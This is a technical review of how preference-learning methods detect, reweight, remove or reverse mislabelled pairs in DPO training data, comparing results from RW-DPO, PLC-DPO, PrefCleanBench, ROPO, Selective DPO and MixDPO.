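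The direction of the estimates hardly differed between methods under these random flips, as expected if such flips shrink margins without changing the ranking. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature and the features had skewed distributions, RW-DPO's direction was off by 32 degrees on average and DPO's by 34. At a flip rate of 40%, no method recovered the direction.

### Flags in a language model

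Detection was much weaker in a real language model. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of labels flipped at random. They made two passes through the data and flagged every label with a weight below 1 in the second pass.

| Flip rate | Labels flagged | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
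| 20% | 15% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

RW-DPO flags flipped labels 2.3 to 2.9 times as often as correct ones, so its flags carry some information. However, it misses more than two thirds of the flips, and at most half of the labels it flags are actually flipped. The number of flags is also a poor guide to the flip rate, since the flagged share rose by only five percentage points when the true rate rose by 20.

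Some UltraFeedback labels were wrong before anyone added flips, and correctly flagging one counts as an error here. These labels could explain some of the false flags, but not the missed flips.

### Win rates that don't depend on finding the flips

Despite the weak detection, RW-DPO trained a good language model. The next table shows how often each model's responses beat those of a model trained with DPO for two passes on the labels without added flips. A separate reward model judged the responses to 2,000 prompts, and 50% means a draw. Luo and colleagues gave rDPO and conservative DPO the true flip rate.

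| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did better with 30% of labels flipped than DPO did without added flips, but this doesn't show that they found and corrected the flips. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped pairs. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the share was 26%, 43% and 51% for RW-DPO. For PLC-DPO, it was 10%, 20% and 30%, which is what spreading the correction at random would give. The two methods still had practically the same average win rate, 54.1% for RW-DPO and 54.0% for PLC-DPO.

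Accuracy on clean test pairs also suggests that RW-DPO and PLC-DPO do not owe their win rates to learning the intended preferences better, since better learning should also have made them rank more pairs correctly. With 30% flips, RW-DPO ranked 61.2% of pairs correctly and PLC-DPO 61.0%, compared with 65.3% for DPO. Conservative DPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, but the lowest win rate.

The results after a single pass suggest another explanation. With no added flips, RW-DPO won 48.8% of comparisons, PLC-DPO 48.5% and DPO 37.8%, all against the same two-pass DPO model. A second pass raised DPO to 50.0%, so the two corrections gained nearly as much as an extra pass did. They may weaken the labels that hold margins down, so that the model moves further from its starting point, as it would with longer training. This could also explain why the win rates stayed level as more labels were flipped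 only after two passes. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2% at 10% flips to 31.6% at 30%.

### PLC-DPO's own detection tests

The tests in *PLC-DPO* conflict with the finding that the method's correction targets flipped labels no better than chance. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flip share was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. The AUROC was 0.73, which means a randomly chosen flipped label had a 73% probability of getting a higher flip share than a randomly chosen unflipped one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

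An AUROC of 0.73 is respectable given the detection limit, because even a perfect model would rank labels with an AUROC of 0.73 if every pair had a true margin of 1. Most flips are still hard to find at that AUROC. If the flip shares had roughly bell-shaped distributions, flagging 11% of correct labels would catch about 37% of the flips, not far from the 31% that RW-DPO caught.

The timing of the measurements may explain the conflict. The PLC-DPO tests collect flip shares during training, and the standard run makes only one pass, so the model scores each label before training on it. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model, after two passes. By then the model may have memorised many flipped labels, so that its predictions no longer contradicted them. They took RW-DPO's weights during the second pass, so their comparison probably puts PLC-DPO at a disadvantage.

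Another test in *PLC-DPO*, which flipped the labels of what the paper calls hard pairs, gave worse results. The AUROC was 0.29 with 5% of labels flipped, 0.37 with 10%, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%. If the hard pairs just had margins near zero, these figures should be close to 0.5. An AUROC of 0.29 means the method tended to give flipped labels lower suspicion scores than the others. At the 5% flip rate, "flip" was also the leading state for 26% of all pairs.

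The tests of the tie state are similarly mixed. The researchers replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses and picked the winners at random. PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 percentage points. At 30% ties, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO, while RE-PO, which has no tie state, won 51.6% against DPO.

However, the method mistook these pairs for flips more than it recognised them as ties. A model trained without the added ties gave them an average tie share of 0.094, against 0.084 for other pairs, and a flip share of 0.194, against 0.127. Labels on tied pairs are random, so a model's preferences disagree with many of them, and from the margin alone these disagreements look like flips.

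On MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, the average tie share was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most of them called the pair a tie. The averages rise in the expected order, but the differences are too small to sort individual pairs. The tie state also contributed little when training on UltraFeedback with no ties or flips added to the data. Removing it lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, whereas removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%.

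## PrefCleanBench: removing, reversing or keeping suspect pairs

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO adjust how far each label is trusted during training. Developers can instead clean the dataset first and then train as usual. For each suspect pair, they can remove it, reverse its label or keep it unchanged. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench.

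### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

The 13 methods use eight signals to pick out suspect pairs. Five of the signals are each used in two methods, one that removes the pairs and one that reverses their labels.

| Signal | Pairs it treats as suspect | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o gives the losing response a higher score | Remove, reverse |
| Reward gap | Lowest average margins from eight reward models trained on the same dataset | Remove, reverse |
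| Unanimous vote | All six public reward models prefer the losing response | Remove, reverse |
| Majority vote | At least four of the six prefer the losing response | Remove, reverse |
| Difficulty gap | The winner's difficulty score is lowest relative to the loser's | Remove, reverse |
| Difficulty | The winner's difficulty score is very low or above 1 | Remove |
| Prompt complexity | All but the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags | Remove |
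| Prompt diversity | All but 6,000 prompts that cover many different tags | Remove |

The difficulty score measures how little a prompt helps a language model predict the response. The last three signals don't measure whether a label is flipped.

Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets: Anthropic's helpful-harmless data (160,800 training pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), UltraFeedback (54,825) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). In the main experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it with DPO for one pass over the data. Both stages used the cleaned data, so reversing a label also changed which response the model learned to imitate. A reward model from outside the voting committee then scored the trained model's answers.

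### Majority-vote removal has the highest reward

The table shows the average reward for the main methods.

| Method | Helpful-harmless | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
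| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompt complexity | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompt diversity | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee rejected gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Removal also beat reversal in 16 of the 20 cases where both used the same signal. But cleaning is risky as a default, since only 22 of the 52 cleaned versions (13 methods on four datasets) beat the original data.

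The largest gap between removal and reversal is on PKU-SafeRLHF, where majority-vote removal scored 8.48 and reversal 3.18. Yeh and Li argue that reversal fails because it can't repair a pair with a bad prompt or two bad responses, and because some of the flagged labels were right. These reasons are plausible but can't explain the whole gap. Removing only the unanimously rejected pairs, which are a subset of the majority-rejected ones, lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing the rest of the majority-rejected pairs as well raised it to 8.48. Perhaps a model trained on this data can end up either refusing harmful requests or answering them, depending on small changes in the data. Repeated training runs would help test this, but the paper doesn't report the variation between runs.

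The reward-gap results give a rough idea of that variation. Removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the helpful-harmless data gave rewards of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. The rewards show no clear trend, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. Noise of that size could explain majority-vote removal's gains over no cleaning on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, but not its gains on the other two datasets.

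Tests with other models show the same split between datasets. Majority-vote removal raised the reward of all five base models on the helpful-harmless data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. With the Llama model and eight training algorithms, including DPO, it raised the reward in 30 of 32 cases.

### Gains without checking any labels

These gains may not come from better labels. Selecting 6,000 prompts by their tags raised the reward on the helpful-harmless data from 6.00 to more than 6.7, although it ignored the labels and discarded over 96% of the prompts. The smaller dataset also reduced training from 2,500 DPO updates to roughly 100.

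A filter could raise the score on this dataset just by shortening training, whichever pairs it removes. *PLC-DPO* tracked several methods during training on the helpful-harmless data, and all of them eventually got worse. The paper attributes this to the starting model already being able to write better responses than those in the dataset. Removing the same number of pairs at random would have tested whether shorter training alone helps, but PrefCleanBench has no such comparison.

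Yeh and Li also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Removing such pairs may improve training, but an improvement wouldn't be evidence that their labels were flipped.

Yeh and Li also compared the majority vote with GPT-4o on the helpful-harmless data. The two mostly disagreed on pairs with responses of similar quality. Yeh and Li argue that when both responses are harmful, GPT-4o keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But the paper's rule keeps a pair when the six models split three to three. If each model voted at random, at least four would reject the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o.

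The evaluation is partly circular because reward models both clean the data and score the results. The main judge was not on the committee, but it may favor the same kinds of responses. Two other reward models also ranked majority-vote removal first in six of eight cases, though one of them has the same design as a committee member.

GPT-4o also compared the models with one trained on the original data, using 200 prompts per dataset. The resulting "win-tie rate" is lenient because ties count as successes, so two equally good models can both score above 50%. Majority-vote removal had the highest rate only on HelpSteer2. On the helpful-harmless data, it scored 70.5%, while prompt complexity scored 76.0%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the unanimously rejected labels had a win-tie rate of 55.5% even though it halved the average reward.

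Yeh and Li acknowledge that without true labels, they can't measure how many bad pairs each method finds or how many good ones it flags. Adding known flips to one of the datasets would have given them part of this information.

### What 10,000 labels are worth after filtering

A simple count shows how accurate the flags have to be. By the error bound for rDPO, the unbiased loss correction, n labels with a flip rate of ε are worth about (1 − 2ε)²n clean labels. This is the same as

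(correct labels − flipped labels)² / all labels.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are flipped. The realistic filter in the table removes 31% of the flipped labels and 12% of the correct ones, close to the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for RW-DPO's flags in a language model.

| Treatment | Labels used | Flip rate | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything and correct the loss | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
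| Remove the pairs flagged by the realistic filter | 8,420 | 16.4% | 3,800 |
| Reverse the same labels | 10,000 | 23.4% | 2,830 |
| Remove exactly the flips | 8,000 | 0% | 8,000 |
| Reverse exactly the flips | 10,000 | 0% | 10,000 |

Perfect detection would more than double the value of the data, but the realistic filter increases it by only about 6%. Even that gain requires correcting the loss for the flips that remain. If the filter discarded 15% of the correct labels instead of 12%, the gain would disappear.

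Reversal does worse than doing nothing here because only 620 of the 1,580 flagged labels are actually flipped, a precision of 39%. Reversing them all corrects 620 labels and makes 960 correct ones wrong. Reversal creates more errors than it fixes whenever precision is below 50%.

Precision above 50% is still not enough for reversal to beat removal. Let s be the share of correct labels minus the share of flipped ones among the unflagged labels. Adding a small group of labels for which that difference is a changes the total worth by about 2as − s² per label, so the group helps only if a is more than half of s. For a flagged group with precision P, a is 1 − 2P if we keep the labels and 2P − 1 if we reverse them. In the example, s is 0.67, which gives approximate cutoffs:

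- Below a precision of 33%, keeping the labels is best.
- Between 33% and 67%, removing the pairs is best.
- Above 67%, reversing the labels is best.

If the unflagged labels were all correct, the cutoffs would be 25% and 75%. The cutoffs also depend on the loss treating all remaining labels alike. A loss with a separate flip rate for flagged labels could extract a little information from them without removing or reversing any, bringing the total worth to about 3,880 in the example.

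The unanimous vote is probably near the upper cutoff on the helpful-harmless data. Yeh and colleagues read pairs whose labels all eight of their reward models contradicted, and attributed 64% to plain mistakes. In PrefCleanBench, reversing unanimously rejected labels did better than removing the pairs on this dataset (6.84 against 6.28), while removal did better for majority-rejected labels (7.29 against 7.01). We would expect this pattern if unanimous flags are more precise, but run-to-run variation could also produce it.

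Reversing labels can also raise a reward score without correcting any slips. When an annotator honestly chose the worse response, reversing the label teaches the model to prefer the better one, as in the reversal test by Wang and colleagues. For average reward, the relevant precision is therefore the share of flagged labels that favor the worse response, which can be higher than the share that are flips.

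### Correct labels on hard pairs

The count assumes that the correct labels a filter discards are a random sample. But a margin-based filter discards those the model disagrees with, and many of these are honest choices on hard pairs. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, and a filter removes every label for B. The remaining labels are unanimous, so DPO pushes the margin towards infinity, whereas with all the labels the margin would settle at about 1. The remaining flips are also a biased sample, mostly those that agree with the model.

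Filtering by difficulty alone has a different effect. Gao and colleagues removed close pairs, which helped when the noise came from chance but not when labels were flipped at random. Keeping only pairs on which the true reward model was at least 80% confident removed more than half the data, yet consistently improved results when the noise came from chance. A threshold of 99% removed too much data and made results worse. A filter that instead compared each label with the true reward model's ranking would have identified every random flip in that experiment, because the original labels followed that ranking.

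### RLTHF: reversing only the most contradicted labels

Reversal is easier to justify when the labels come from a language model and people can check some of them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method that works this way:

1. A language model labels every pair, following a written description of what the users prefer.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, and the method sorts the pairs by margin.
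3. The sorted margins fall steeply at first and then level off. The bend between the two parts, called the elbow, marks the end of the strongly supported labels.
4. If the elbow is at a margin of m, the method reverses every label with a margin below −m without asking anyone.
5. People label pairs starting from −m, where the language model's labels are still often wrong but reversal is less safe.
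6. The reward model trains again on the human labels and the machine labels that are most likely to be correct, and the process repeats.

Before any labels are reversed, people also check a sample of the most strongly supported ones, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. This guards against a language model that has the preferences backwards, which could not be detected from the margins alone.

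Starting at −m instead of zero makes sense given the cutoffs. A precision of 67% means odds of two to one that a label is flipped. If the margins are accurate, those odds require a margin log 2, or about 0.7, below the break-even point from Bayes' rule. This puts the cut at −2.1 for a flip rate of 20% and −2.9 for 10%. The elbow is only a rough substitute for this cut, because its position depends on the shape of the curve and not directly on the flip rate.

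On the helpful-harmless and summarization data, the method matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human labels. DPO models trained on the resulting data beat models trained on all the human labels. These results are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the automatic reversals contributed. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded human labels, so a reversal can correct the language model's mistakes by this standard, but it can't show that a human label was flipped.

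### ROPO: a filter with a noise-aware loss

*ROPO* combines filtering with a loss that limits the damage from flips the filter misses. It alternates between training the model and removing the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then generates new responses to the prompts from the removed pairs and adds pairs in which an original response is labeled as better than a new one, though nobody has compared them.

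At the default setting, the loss is about 0.25 times the DPO loss plus 3.5 times the sigmoid loss, the symmetric loss that SymPO also uses. A label's weight is 1.00 at a margin of zero and 0.26 at −6, so strongly contradicted labels lose most but never all of their influence.

For a fixed model, the sigmoid part and the DPO loss both fall as the margin rises, so they put the pairs in the same order. The paper argues that the sigmoid part separates flipped labels from correct ones better, but any difference in detection must come from what the model learned in training. Among the fifth of labels with the highest loss in the summarization data, 60% were flipped when the model had trained with ROPO, against about 34% with DPO, probably because the DPO model had fitted more of the flipped labels.

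If 20% of the labels were flipped, a precision of 60% would mean that the filter caught 60% of the flips and discarded 10% of the correct labels. By the count, removal would then make 10,000 labels worth 5,120 clean ones, compared with 4,620 for reversal and 3,600 for keeping everything. The filter would be much more useful than one with RW-DPO's rates, but still not precise enough to justify reversing the labels it flags.

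An ablation on UltraFeedback measures how much each part of ROPO contributes to the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Sigmoid loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The paper calls filtering the most effective part, but in these figures changing the loss helped more. At 40% flips, changing the loss added 3.7 percentage points to the win rate and the filter added another 1.7. At 20% flips, the gains were 1.4 and 0.6 points. With 805 test prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is about one point, so the filter's contribution at 20% flips is hard to distinguish from zero.

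ROPO's lead was much larger on summaries, where it won 77.8% of comparisons with 20% of labels flipped, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 54.4% for rDPO. But it already led DPO by 16 points with no added flips. The paper's explanation is that the original labels were noisy. ROPO probably also gained from longer training. With 20% flips, its win rate rose from 68.8% after one pass to 77.8% after three, while DPO's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%.

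### Filters and robust losses in the same tests

The tests in *PLC-DPO* show that always discarding a fixed share of the data is risky. The next table gives the average win rates of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models against DPO models trained on the same labels, using two preference datasets. A win rate can rise because DPO got worse, even if the other method did not improve.

| Training data | ROPO | PLC-DPO | Dr. DPO | RE-PO |
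|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, no added flips | 25.9% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| Nectar, 20% flips | 56.5% | 56.5% | 51.8% | 49.4% |
| Nectar, 30% flips | 69.3% | 72.3% | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| ORPO-mix, no added flips | 50.3% | 50.9% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flips | 62.0% | 60.5% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flips | 68.7% | 69.5% | 51.9% | 49.8% |

When a fifth of the labels are flipped, ROPO does about as well as PLC-DPO, and both do much better than Dr. DPO, which only reweights pairs. But on the original Nectar data, ROPO loses three quarters of its comparisons with DPO. It averaged only 39.0% on HH_Golden, where the preferences are very clear. Discarding a fifth of a clean dataset should not do this much harm by itself, since the remaining 8,000 of every 10,000 labels would still be clean. ROPO's loss function or its generated pairs may be part of the cause.

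The same tests include a method called "rDPO", which had the second-best overall average. The name suggests the loss correction by Chowdhury and colleagues, but PrefCleanBench's list of baselines cites Park and colleagues' *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which is about controlling response length. PrefCleanBench cites Chowdhury and colleagues elsewhere for the robust loss, so it isn't clear which method the researchers ran. These results therefore aren't evidence for or against correcting the loss for flips.

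In linear simulations with random flips, Luo and colleagues found an average relative error of 0.410 for trimmed logistic regression, a filter, and 0.406 for rDPO, the unbiased correction. This small difference is consistent with the small gain in the count.

The filter did better when flips occurred only on clear pairs. It missed the true direction by 5.4 degrees on average, compared with 8.4 for rDPO and 8.6 for DPO. At a flip rate of 10%, the filter's 94% detection rate and 0.4% false-flag rate in that test would make 10,000 labels about as informative as 8,800 clean ones, compared with 6,400 without filtering. But the forward correction, which removes nothing, was off by only 5.3 degrees. It gives little weight to strongly contradicted labels, so it gets much of the benefit of a filter without deciding which pairs to remove.

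Corrections can increase error when no labels are flipped. In that case, the same simulations gave a relative error of 0.162 for DPO, 0.311 for the forward correction and 0.445 for rDPO.

PrefCleanBench also tested majority-vote removal in combination with rDPO, here citing Chowdhury and colleagues. The table shows the average reward with and without removal.

| Training | Helpful-harmless | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
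|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| rDPO, all pairs | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| DPO after removal | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| rDPO after removal | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Removal helped rDPO on every dataset, but rDPO did worse than DPO both before and after removal. Yeh and Li's list of training settings doesn't include the flip rate ε they gave rDPO. If that rate was too high for these datasets, rDPO would have pushed the margins too far. A filter that removes flips makes this more likely, because the correct ε is lower for the remaining pairs than for the original data.

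## Difficult examples: telling mislabelled pairs from hard ones

A filter that discards correctly labelled hard pairs may do no harm. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that developers should drop such pairs anyway, because pairs beyond a model's ability damage training even when the labels are right.

### Ranking pairs by validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues first measured how late in training a model learns each held-out pair by recording the step after which DPO's implicit margin on that pair stayed above 0.4. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained ten times on different subsets, learned 300 test pairs in much the same order.

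Tracking every step is expensive, so they rank training pairs by validation loss instead:

1. Split the dataset in half at random and train a DPO model on each half.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on the half it did not train on.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, then average the three losses for each pair.

This loss has a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the learning order. It is also a decreasing function of the model's margin for the labelled winner, falling from 3.05 at a margin of −3 to 0.69 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. The most "difficult" pairs are therefore those where the models favour the labelled loser, which is the same signal that most methods use to flag flipped labels.

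### Training on the easy half

Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained only on the easiest 50% of pairs in UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% in a smaller dataset, Argilla's dpo-mix-7k. Sorting these pairs by difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference. The charts plot win rates throughout training, so they also show what the same number of random pairs achieves. Shorter training is therefore a less likely explanation for the gains than it was in PrefCleanBench.

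Selective DPO, the resulting method, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Mistral, length-controlled | Llama 8B | Llama, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO after reversing labels that a reward model contradicts | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
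| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.4 | 12.7% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Dropping the difficult half lowered the Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 30.4% with DPO to 14.5% with Selective DPO. Keeping the easiest 60% instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of maths examples, which tend to rank as difficult. At least some of the discarded labels were probably correct and useful.

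### Mislabelled, or beyond the model's capacity?

Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of the Argilla pairs to test whether mislabelling explains the harm. The Mistral model's performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that label noise is not the main cause.

But reversing labels helps only if most of them are wrong. If 10% of all labels were flipped, and every flip was among the most difficult 40%, a quarter of the labels in that group would be wrong, and reversing the whole group would raise that to three quarters. Reversing only the most difficult few percent would have been a better test.

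The examples in the paper's appendix suggest that the difficult pairs include both mislabelled and hard ones. Near the 60th percentile of loss, the labels are correct but the tasks need particular skills, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. The pairs with the highest loss include likely labelling mistakes. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip, and the label favours a response that goes on to describe the route at length over one that just adds the punctuation. Difficult pairs also did more harm on UltraFeedback, which Gao, Li and colleagues describe as containing mislabelled examples, than on the cleaner Argilla data.

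Their main evidence for a capacity limit comes from Qwen models of three sizes, trained on the Argilla pairs in order from easy to difficult. The 3-billion-parameter model performed best after 64% of the data, the 7-billion-parameter model after 71% and the 14-billion-parameter model after 81%. If all the difficult labels were wrong, a larger model should not benefit from seeing more of them.

But a larger model may also be better at ranking the pairs. If it puts the flipped labels closer to the end, it can use more of the data before reaching them, even if every model has the capacity to learn every correct pair. Each model appears to have used its own ranking, so the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Training all three sizes on the same order would help separate them. In a related test, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the 3-billion model's ranking than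 with its own, so the choice of ranking does affect performance.

### Keeping close pairs but changing the loss

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue against discarding difficult pairs. They call a pair difficult if language models gave its two responses similar ratings when the dataset was built. Their method, MixDPO, sorts UltraFeedback by the rating gap and trains with DPO on all but the 7,387 closest pairs. On those it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the preferred response and ignores the other one.

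The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Arena-Hard is a second set of test prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |

MixDPO is best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on Arena-Hard. Selective DPO's large gain disappears in this comparison after length control, although the Selective DPO paper found a gain on both measures. The two papers used different judges.

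An ablation addresses the dispute more directly by comparing fine-tuning on the close pairs with dropping them, after the same DPO training on the easier pairs. Fine-tuning gave a higher length-controlled win rate, with little loss in the ordinary win rate. But the benefit depends on choosing the right pairs. When Pang and colleagues moved 30,653 pairs to fine-tuning instead of 7,387, the ordinary win rate fell to 2.6%, below the starting model's 10.2%. Swapping the closest tenth of pairs with the next tenth lowered the length-controlled rate from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below DPO.

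These results show that the responses in close pairs can be useful, but they don't show that the labels are right. Fine-tuning never compares the two responses, so if a label on a near-tie is wrong, the model imitates a response of almost equal quality. The label matters more with DPO. Training the Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs of equally rated responses lowered its win rate from 10.2% to between 6% and 8%, though a Mistral model improved slightly when trained on such pairs.

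### Two meanings of "difficult"

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they rank pairs by different measures. Validation loss depends on whether the model agrees with the label, whereas the rating gap is computed from the ratings, which the label always follows. The next table shows where each measure would place four kinds of pair if the model had learned clear preferences with a margin of 3.

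| Kind of pair | By rating gap | By validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with the right label | Easy | Easy (0.05) |
| Clear, but with the two ratings swapped by mistake | Easy | Most difficult (3.05) |
| Nearly tied | Difficult | In between (0.69) |
| Clear to people, but the model can't judge it | Easy | In between or difficult |

So MixDPO trains on a swapped label with DPO, as if it were an easy pair, while Selective DPO would probably drop it.

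Pang and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between the rating gap and validation loss. Taken literally, this would mean that pairs with wide gaps are the hardest to learn, so they presumably mean that the two measures of difficulty agree. Gao, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings overlap heavily between their easy, medium and difficult groups. A correlation can appear across a large dataset but be too weak to classify individual pairs.

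An earlier paper, *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), instead calls a pair hard if a language model represents its two responses with similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues sampled 200 helpful-harmless pairs from each of several groups and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less often on the pairs with similar vectors, which the paper treats as evidence of more labelling errors.

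However, hard pairs would lower the match rate even without any errors, just as they would lower agreement between people. The training results are weak evidence too. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the dissimilar half gave a harmlessness win rate of 72%, against 66% for the similar half, each measured on 100 prompts. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.0074, but its standard errors imply about 0.07, or seven percentage points.

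A more careful prompt could tell an AI judge to leave hard pairs alone. For the helpful-harmless data, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) asks a language model to report a contradiction only if a label is objectively flipped, and not if the choice is a toss-up or both options are poor. The judge still has to recognise the hard pairs. In *VA-Judger* (2026), which concerns preferences between video clips with sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 hard pairs, so the researchers had people label all 9,146 hard pairs in their training data.

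### Why loss, margin and unstable predictions flag both kinds

A model tends to learn broad patterns first. A flipped label on a clear pair contradicts those patterns, so its loss stays high until the model memorises it. A correct label can also have a high loss if the model hasn't learned the skill needed to judge the pair.

Changes in a model's predictions during training aren't enough to tell mislabelled pairs from hard ones, because both can produce them. Small updates push the margin on a near-tie back and forth across zero, while the prediction on a flipped label changes when the model stops following the general pattern and memorises the label.

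In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) tested this on photographs in 200 categories by introducing hardness and label noise separately. They made some categories harder by giving them fewer examples, making their examples more varied, or altering images to lie closer to the boundary with another category. They also replaced labels at random, up to 40% of them in the noisiest categories. Loss rose and confidence fell as either hardness or label noise increased.

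As training progressed, hard images moved closer to others with the same label in the model's internal features, while mislabelled images often did not, because they looked different from the other images with that label. Forouzesh and Thiran measured each image's distance from the average of its labelled category when training accuracy first reached 50%, and combined that distance with how often the model had predicted the label during training.

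Each table cell gives the share of mislabelled images removed, followed by the share of hard images kept.

| Source of hardness | Highest-loss half removed | Lowest-margin half removed | Distance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 69% / 3% | 86% / 0.1% | 46% / 61% |
| Varied examples | 73% / 38% | 90% / 37% | 43% / 68% |
| Close to the boundary | 82% / 46% | 99% / 51% | 68% / 77% |

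The combined method kept many more hard images but missed more than half of the mislabelled ones in two of the three cases. A filter based on total loss over training did better with varied examples, removing 63% of mislabelled images and keeping 69% of hard ones. But when hardness came from having few examples, it kept only 12% of the hard images. The best signal therefore depends on why the images are hard.

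*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) reached a similar conclusion after comparing 13 scoring methods on eight kinds of difficulty. Random label errors were much easier to find than plausible ones, such as a handwritten 1 labelled as a 7. Methods that tracked the model's confidence during training worked best overall. Scoring examples by their distance from a typical one also worked well on plausible errors, but the paper recommends this mainly for finding unusual images, not mislabelled ones. It also acknowledges that none of the scores can be used to identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

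Nobody appears to have repeated these controlled comparisons for preference pairs. The nearest equivalent is a set of tests of PLC-DPO on tied pairs, which it classified as flips more often than as ties.

The distance signal would not transfer easily, because "preferred" is not a visual category like "dog". One could take the winner's features minus the loser's, v, and measure its distance from the dataset average, c. The squared distance is

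|v|² + |c|² − 2 v·c.

Reversing the label turns v into −v, so if c is fixed, only the last term changes. But v·c is itself the margin of a reward model with weights c, so the distance would give no information about the label's direction beyond what this margin gives.

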